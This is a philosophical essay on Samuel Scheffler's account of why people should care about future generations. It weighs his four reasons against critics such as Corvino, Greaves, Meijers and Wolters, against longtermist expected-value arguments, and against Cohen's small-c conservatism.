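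According to Westerink's account of pages 76–77, Scheffler explains why mutual dependence should motivate anyone by relying on John Rawls's idea that the urge to return good for good is "a deep human tendency". For example, a son whose mother cared for him wants to care for her when she is old. Such an urge arises only if a person's upbringing has developed the tendency and she recognises that the relationship is reciprocal. Scheffler thinks our dependence on later people is similar enough to ordinary cases that people who respond to reciprocity elsewhere will respond to it here, once they notice it. He is less sure that they will notice, because we take humanity's survival for granted.

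The mother, though, looked after her son on purpose, while our successors help us without meaning to and will mostly never know that they did. Corvino makes a similar point against indirect reciprocity. The people who built the first railways were thinking of their own needs, and the lines outlasted them, so we owe less in return than we would for a gift. The same reasoning weakens our debt to successors who sustain our confidence only because we expect them to exist. A novelist and her readers may be a better comparison than mother and son. She will never meet most of them, and they do not read in order to give her work a point, yet many novelists feel a real debt to their readers, though a milder one than a son feels to his mother.

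### Corvino's researcher

Corvino accepts that much of our work has value partly because others will continue it. He denies that this could support a theory of justice as reciprocity, and thinks we need later generations mainly for economic reasons. He gives the example of the Channel Tunnel, which cost £9.5 billion and employed more than 15,000 workers between 1988 and 1994. Private investors paid for it, 80% through debt, in return for a 55-year concession that was later extended to 99 years. The company paid its first dividend only in 2009. In Corvino's view, unborn passengers helped pay the workers in advance, since investors would not have lent the money without expecting future passengers.

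The dependence can also be indirect, through the generations in between. If we learned that the sun would explode in 2100, nobody would want to buy long-term bonds in 2070, so a saver in 2040 would already have less reason to invest in them.

To compare this dependence with the one Scheffler describes, Corvino divides our motives for working into three groups. "Career" covers pay, conditions and how interesting the work is, "community" covers the standing it gives us with other people, and "cause" covers the good it does. He then tells a story in two stages.

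In the first example, aliens release an undetectable virus that makes everyone sterile. They tell only a cancer researcher, and threaten to kill her if she reveals it within a year. Her research can no longer achieve its purpose, because any cure will come too late. But she still has her salary, her colleagues' respect and problems she enjoys solving. Corvino thinks these give her good reasons to continue her research.

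In the second stage, a friend the researcher confided in tells the authorities after the year is up, and soon everybody knows. Investors withdraw because they will never see a return. Voters want public money spent on people who need it now. Even if she can pay for her own laboratory, others regard her as wasting money on a private hobby. Corvino thinks that she will now give up. Since she had already lost the cause in the first stage, he concludes that losing her career and community made the difference, and that the importance of later generations to us is a matter of "economics, not axiology".

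The first stage does count against one of Scheffler's statements. He writes that imminent extinction would make many activities pointless, so that it would be "instrumentally irrational" to continue them (p. 55). But it is rational for a researcher to continue if she needs the salary and likes the puzzles. She could still have lost most of what made the work worth doing, though. Scheffler's main claim is about whether people can pursue their activities with confidence in their value, and this researcher would have to pretend to have that confidence in front of her colleagues.

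The researcher's standing in the first stage also depends on other people not knowing the truth. They admire her because they think her work will save lives. When they learn the truth in the second stage, she loses their admiration because her work no longer serves that purpose. Some of the money disappears for the same reason, since Corvino includes funders who only wanted to do good. So the second stage does not separate economics from value as cleanly as he needs. It also doesn't show which of her three motives mattered most, because she stops once all three have gone. To find out, we would also have to ask what she would do if she lost her pay and status while humanity's future remained secure. Some people in that position would look for another way to serve the same cause.

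We still depend on later people in a second way, as customers, borrowers and taxpayers. This gives even people who care only about their own income a reason to care about future generations, as Corvino intended. He admits that Scheffler does not want to frame the matter as self-interest, so the two are largely answering different questions. The economic reason also supports a weaker duty. Corvino concludes that we must leave later people just well enough off to carry on what we have begun, and only as long as we gain more from doing so than we give up. Scheffler wants our successors to flourish, and someone who was grateful to them would do more than the minimum needed to sustain the bond market.

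### Whether this reciprocity is moral

Scheffler claims that reciprocity strongly and stably influences what people see reason to do, whether or not they have a duty. He says that this is not a moral claim (p. 79). Meijers and Wolters find it "a bit elusive" how non-moral reasons could arise from mutual dependence. They suspect that people who respond to reciprocity in ordinary cases do so at least partly for moral reasons.

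The history of the idea supports the doubt that reciprocity is a non-moral reason. As Gentile and Sacconi (2026) explain, reciprocity in Rawls's theory of justice is a principle for fair terms of social cooperation. Rawls therefore treats the tendency Scheffler borrows from him as part of an account of how people come to be just. Some cases look non-moral, such as neighbours who swap vegetables because they enjoy it, but if one of them took for years and never gave, the other would probably feel wronged. If the doubt is correct, Scheffler has three non-moral reasons and one moral one. He could accept that, because a duty to return benefits is still different from a duty to promote everyone's welfare.

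### Four reasons or fewer

Scheffler does not claim to have settled how the four reasons fit together, and his critics simplify them in different ways. Greaves treats reciprocity as an addition to interest, since both rest on our needing later people, and love as a special case of valuation, since humanity is one of the things we value. Meijers and Wolters trace the other three reasons back to love.

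If Greaves is right, the list shortens to interest and valuation, with love absorbed into valuation and reciprocity into interest. Both mergers lose a distinction. Valuing something includes believing it to be valuable, but Jonathan Bennett called his own preference for humanity's continuation "unprincipled". Treating all love of humanity as valuation therefore leaves out people who are simply fond of their species. Treating reciprocity as interest overlooks that reciprocity can last longer. An old woman on the last day of her life has almost no interest left for her successors to serve, but she may still feel that she owes them something for the confidence she has enjoyed over sixty years of work.

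Four independent reasons would appeal to people with different temperaments, and an objection to one would not undermine the others. But if Meijers and Wolters are right that all four rest on love, a person without it has none of them, and any doubt about whether humanity deserves our love also applies to the other three. Meijers and Wolters suspect that nobody can answer that doubt without a moral commitment, in which case even Scheffler's non-moral reasons would have a moral foundation. Their view fits reciprocity well, especially its emotional half, because we would not be distressed by the loss of successors we did not care about. But it fits valuation badly, since a music lover who is indifferent to humanity still wants there to be singers.

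## Attachment or impartial beneficence as the basis of concern

All four of Scheffler's reasons start from something a person already cares about. Greaves instead defends what she calls the standard account. On that account, future people matter whether or not anyone alive now is attached to them, and there may be so many of them that even slight changes in their prospects are enormously important.

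### The impartial case

The argument combines the moral claim that everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live, with the forecast that a vast number of people will live if humanity does not die out early. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that how much an event matters morally does not depend on when it happens. For the forecast, Greaves uses a figure of 10¹⁶, or ten million billion, and considers it fairly conservative.

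Suppose that 10¹⁶ people are yet to live and something raises the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001%, or one in ten million. The expected loss is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹, or a billion lives. Greaves compares this to an event that kills 10% of the population over the next century. She makes the same comparison for anything that lowers the well-being of all future people by 0.00001%. No individual would notice such a loss, but over 10¹⁶ people it adds up to the welfare of a billion lives. She names climate change, engineered pandemics and unaligned artificial intelligence among the threats that could do this kind of damage.

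Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply the argument by comparing how many lives $100 can be expected to save through malaria bednets and through pandemic prevention. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For pandemics, they put the risk of extinction over the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000 and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth. Each $100 then lowers the chance of extinction by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If we expect 10²⁴ future beings, their main estimate, this is equivalent to saving 200 million lives. With 10¹⁸ future beings the figure is 200, and with 10¹⁴ it is 0.02, slightly less than for bednets.

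Much therefore depends on how many lives the future will contain. The main estimate gives some weight to humanity settling other planets and to conscious digital minds. The lowest assumes that we stay on Earth and last about as long as a typical mammal species. On the lowest estimate, NASA's past Spaceguard Survey of asteroids still beats bednets, at 0.05 lives per $100, but a search for the remaining large asteroids does not. Of the worked examples that people could still fund, only AI safety research beats bednets on that estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. The calculations also assume that future lives will be good on average and that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, though Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion still holds under several changes to these assumptions.

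### Scheffler's objections to population axiology

In *Attachment and Axiology*, the book's fourth chapter, Scheffler says that many philosophers are looking for a population axiology, a ranking of population outcomes, from which they hope to derive a principle of beneficence that spells out our responsibility to bring about the best ones. They still disagree about which axiology to adopt, and the online article *Population Ethics* surveys five major approaches.

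The disagreement matters a great deal in judging the risk of extinction. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, counts every good life that never happens as a loss. Other philosophers deny that adding a happy person makes the world better, and might count only the harm to people who already exist. About eight billion people are alive now, so a one-in-ten-million risk of killing them all amounts to 800 expected deaths, compared with a billion lives lost on the total utilitarian's count.

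In the third of his Oxford lectures, Scheffler called it a mistake to think our reasons for caring about future generations are "hostage to our ability to construct a satisfactory population axiology". Someone who loves humanity has a reason to protect it today, whatever philosophers eventually decide about total and average welfare. Defenders of beneficence don't have to wait for a complete theory either, so this is a smaller advantage for attachment than it seems. They can be sure that a miserable future is worse than a happy one of the same size without a theory that ranks every pair of populations. They would have to take a side in the dispute over population axiology, however, to claim that extinction would be a million times worse than the deaths it caused.

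In the lecture, Scheffler also asked why anybody would care how an axiology, or account of what is good, ranked distant futures, even if philosophers all came to accept it. Greaves answers that we all have some moral reason to promote the good, a claim she thinks most people accept. That explains why we should care about the ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that we will. Scheffler suspects that this approach underestimates our concern for future generations because it leaves out most of our reasons for it. He thinks it also misrepresents that concern, because we want the chain of generations to continue and flourish, which is more specific than wanting future people to have as much welfare as possible.

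Scheffler allows in the book's abstract that beneficence, "properly understood", has a role in our thinking about the future. As Meijers and Wolters explain, he also recognises attachment-independent reasons (pp. 97–102), which rest on a thing's value whether or not the person concerned is attached to it. A museum visitor who is bored by rugs still has some reason to tell a guard that moths are eating one. Likewise, if humanity is valuable, a person who feels no love for it has some reason to help it survive. Scheffler considers these reasons weaker than the ones that come from attachment. He also denies that a thing's intrinsic value is enough to give us a reason to create more of it. For example, the value of paintings can give us a reason to save one from a fire, but not by itself a reason to make more. A total utilitarian, by contrast, sees a reason to add happy people to the world just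 because their lives would be good.

### The conservative disposition

Scheffler explains how attachments give us reasons by drawing on G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher who defended what he called small-c conservatism. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes it as a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable.

Cohen offers a choice between adding something worth 5 units of value without destroying anything and adding something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Suppose we own a statue worth 5. We could put a second statue, also worth 5, beside it, or destroy it to make way for one worth 10. Either way, we end up with 10 units of value. People who care only about the total would be indifferent, and if the new statue were worth 11, they would destroy the old one. Cohen would keep the old statue. He thinks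 that anyone who happily makes the exchange has valued the statue only for the beauty it contains, when it was worth caring about for itself.

Scheffler gives this conservatism a different basis. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) points out that for Cohen the statue's own value is enough to give us a reason to preserve it, while for Scheffler we have to value it ourselves. In the lecture, Scheffler argued that valuing involves attachment, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that we cannot be acquainted with something that has never existed. A man cannot be attached to the friends he will make in ten years as he is to the friends he has now. Everyone who values anything will therefore favour some existing things over possible replacements. Stronger reasons can outweigh this preference, and it leaves plenty of room for making new things. Preserving old things is also active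 work, as Scheffler remarked, and often takes imagination.

Wanting to protect what exists now can lead us to care about people who don't exist yet. A choral tradition, like much else we are attached to, can last only if later people carry it on, so looking after it commits us to caring about the future. The same is true of humanity for anyone who loves it. And since human beings constantly invent new ways of living, Scheffler thinks that wanting to preserve humanity also means wanting that open-ended history to continue.

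We can imagine a choice like Cohen's about humanity itself. Suppose we could painlessly replace humanity with another species whose members would be slightly happier. A total utilitarian would have a reason to do so, but a person with the conservative disposition would have a strong reason to refuse, and I suspect most people would agree with her.

Utilitarians can explain some of this resistance. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that they can handle many cases like Cohen's by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value, so that the old statue is worth more than its beauty alone would make it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, grounds conservatism in our psychological attachment to things that are part of our lives, and notes that severing attachments is painful. A utilitarian can count that pain against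 the exchange. But if the pain were the only objection, a drug that dulled it would make the exchange acceptable.

Nebel objects that Scheffler's version covers too little. Nebel does not value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them disappear if he could easily prevent it. Scheffler can appeal to attachment-independent reasons, though Nebel would say that these need their own explanation. Nebel also finds the requirement of acquaintance too strict, since people value parts of their heritage that vanished before they were born. Perhaps they value the thought of those things. But then we could equally value the thought of things to come, and the difference between past and future that Scheffler relies on would begin to disappear. This would damage his defence of conservatism more than his case for caring about our successors, because we could then be attached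 to those successors more directly.

### Is it irrational to favour what already exists?

The conservative disposition conflicts with temporal neutrality, the view that when something happens should make no difference to how much we care about it. Philosophers who agree on little else have accepted this view as applied to a single life. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) quotes John Rawls endorsing the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's claim that a rational person cares equally about all parts of her life. Sidgwick thought this was common sense, but Scheffler replies that he was "almost certainly mistaken". Most of us would rather learn that a long and painful operation is behind us than that a shorter one is still to come. This preference makes no sense if pain matters equally whenever it occurs.

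A common preference can still be irrational. In the lecture, Scheffler defended the way our attachments depend on time by arguing that we have no neutral alternative to adopt. Nobody could be as attached to children not yet conceived as to the children they have, or love the great novels of the next century as they love *Middlemarch*. A critic could recommend that we give up attachments altogether, but that would be an objection to all attachments and would not show that their dependence on time is a mistake.

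I find this convincing about attachment, but it doesn't refute the impartial moral claim. We have no personal attachment to most people alive today or to people in 2300, so the limits on attachment cannot justify caring less about a famine in 2300 than about a distant famine now. Greaves and her colleagues' claim is about how much such events matter, so they can accept everything Scheffler says about friends and novels. He would have to reply that impartial concern is only one part of our moral outlook. In the lecture he rejected the idea that impartiality is the default and that any departure from it needs a special justification.

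### Does the account justify concern or describe it?

Greaves complains that Scheffler's appeals to love and valuation describe our concern without justifying it, and her complaint extends to his whole account. She thinks this description has a practical benefit, because people may be more willing to act once they discover that they care. But she suggests that his reasons must be prudential or moral, or else they are only observations that we care, rather than reasons to care.

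Friendship suggests that her list is incomplete. If someone asks why you are crossing the city to hear a mediocre amateur cellist, "she's my friend" is a good answer. It doesn't just describe your psychology, because it explains why you should go and a stranger need not. You may not be going for your own benefit, and you may have no duty to go. Scheffler thinks our reasons to care about humanity work in the same way, because attachment to something worth valuing gives us reasons that its value alone does not.

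The comparison also shows a limit of the account. "She's my friend" cannot persuade someone who has never met the cellist. Likewise, someone indifferent to humanity and everything that depends on it can agree that other people have Scheffler's reasons but deny having them herself. Scheffler can offer her only the weaker attachment-independent reasons and beneficence. Greaves's question about why we should worry is most pressing for this person, and Greaves's account has more to offer her.

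### Is it distinct from utilitarianism?

Scheffler complains that the broadly utilitarian approach makes our reasons for concern a matter of moral duty (pp. 25–26) and relies on sympathy to motivate us (p. 35). Greaves thinks he has exaggerated the contrast. Utilitarians care first about how good outcomes are, and whether we have a duty to bring about the best one is a further question. Some, known as scalar utilitarians, rank actions as better or worse without using the idea of duty. Wilkinson reported that Julian Savulescu described the way future people's claims can swallow up our own as a moral "black hole". A scalar utilitarian would say that it is better to give up more for future people, but not that we act wrongly if we stop.

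She also denies that sympathy is the only motive available. Most utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have had a richer account of human motivation. On her reading, future generations matter, decent people recognise this, and so they come to love humanity and take satisfaction in work that will benefit it. Scheffler's reasons then become part of a utilitarian account.

She is right about duty and motive. But if we loved humanity only for how good it is, we ought to be willing to transfer that love to something better, which the conservative disposition rules out. The two views also differ over numbers, as my own example may help show. Suppose two futures each last a million years, or ten thousand centuries, and everybody in both has a flourishing life, with a welfare of 80. In the smaller future a billion people live in each century, and in the larger one ten billion do.

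| | Smaller future | Larger future |
|---|---|---|
| People in all | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Welfare of each | 80 | 80 |
| Total welfare | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

A total utilitarian ranks the larger future ten times as high. Scheffler's reasons may not favour either, because in both futures the chain of generations continues, people sing and do research, and we have successors to give our work a point. Wallace's claim that love of humanity is not direct concern for individual future people fits this indifference.

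The difference could affect what we do. Suppose we can either have the smaller future for certain or take a gamble with an 11% chance of the larger future and an 89% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has an expected total of 0.11 × 8 × 10¹⁵ = 8.8 × 10¹⁴, which is more than 8 × 10¹⁴, and the people alive today are too few to alter the result. A total utilitarian who maximises expected welfare would take the gamble, but anyone who loved humanity would be horrified by it.

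The example separates Scheffler from total utilitarians but not from everyone who believes in beneficence, since someone who ranks futures by average welfare would also be indifferent between these two futures. Indifference to numbers is plausible here only because all the lives are good. If the choice were between a thousand people in agony and a billion people in agony, the numbers would obviously matter, and Scheffler would need beneficence to explain why.

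### A hidden ranking of outcomes

Meijers and Wolters suspect that Scheffler has an axiology of his own, meaning a ranking of outcomes as better or worse, though perhaps one that ignores how many people there are. They argue that if we have reasons to want humanity to continue and flourish that don't depend on our attachments, a world where it does must be better than one where it doesn't.

Wanting something does not always involve ranking worlds. A father can want his daughter to win a race without thinking that the world would be better if she did. This reply works for reasons that depend on attachment, but less well for attachment-independent reasons, which rest on humanity's value regardless of anyone's attachment to it. Scheffler could accept this point, since one can judge that a flourishing future is better than extinction without having a complete theory that compares every possible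 population.

Suppose Scheffler said that the two futures in the example are equally good, and welfare in the larger one then fell from 80 to 79. The larger future would now be worse than the smaller one, even though it contains ninety thousand billion more people with excellent lives. Many philosophers would reject that conclusion, and Scheffler would face the kind of puzzle he wanted to avoid. He can avoid it by refusing to compare the two futures at all. Meijers and Wolters count immunity to population puzzles among the virtues of his account, and say that it provides a second line of defence against indifference. The drawback is that his reasons give no guidance when a policy will affect how many people there are.

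### How much the reasons weigh

Meijers and Wolters' other objection is that Scheffler's reasons are too weak. They imagine a philosopher who explains at length that people in rich countries have non-moral reasons, arising from their own values, to want an end to global poverty. The philosopher would probably be right, but those reasons would be trivial beside the badness and wrongness of poverty itself. They think Scheffler's reasons are just as trivial beside the badness and wrongness of future people leading miserable lives. They add that his reasons are easy to override, since nothing obliges us to act on them, and that the chief value of these reasons may be motivational.

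The comparison is persuasive for harms such as climate change. If people in 2150 are going to lose their homes to floods, that is a far better reason to act than our fondness for choral music. It is less persuasive for extinction. Poor people exist and can complain of their treatment, but if humanity dies out peacefully, the people who are never born have no complaint. A total utilitarian will still see an immense loss, but those who reject that view have fewer moral reasons for wanting humanity to go on, and Scheffler's reasons could make up much of their case. In his 2025 chapter, Scheffler describes the relationship more modestly than he did in the book, saying that these reasons may "complement and cooperate with" our moral motives.

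Meijers and Wolters suggest that we may owe it to our contemporaries to ensure humanity's survival, which would give Scheffler's reasons moral force. We would then have obligations *regarding* future people without owing anything *to* them. An oil company that put the future at risk would be wronging the teachers, researchers and parents of today whose lives depend on it. This answers the charge that we may ignore Scheffler's reasons whenever we like, without relying on a population axiology. But the obligation would extend only as far as living people's projects do. If their work would still have a point if their successors were merely comfortable, they could not demand on their own behalf that we do more for those successors.
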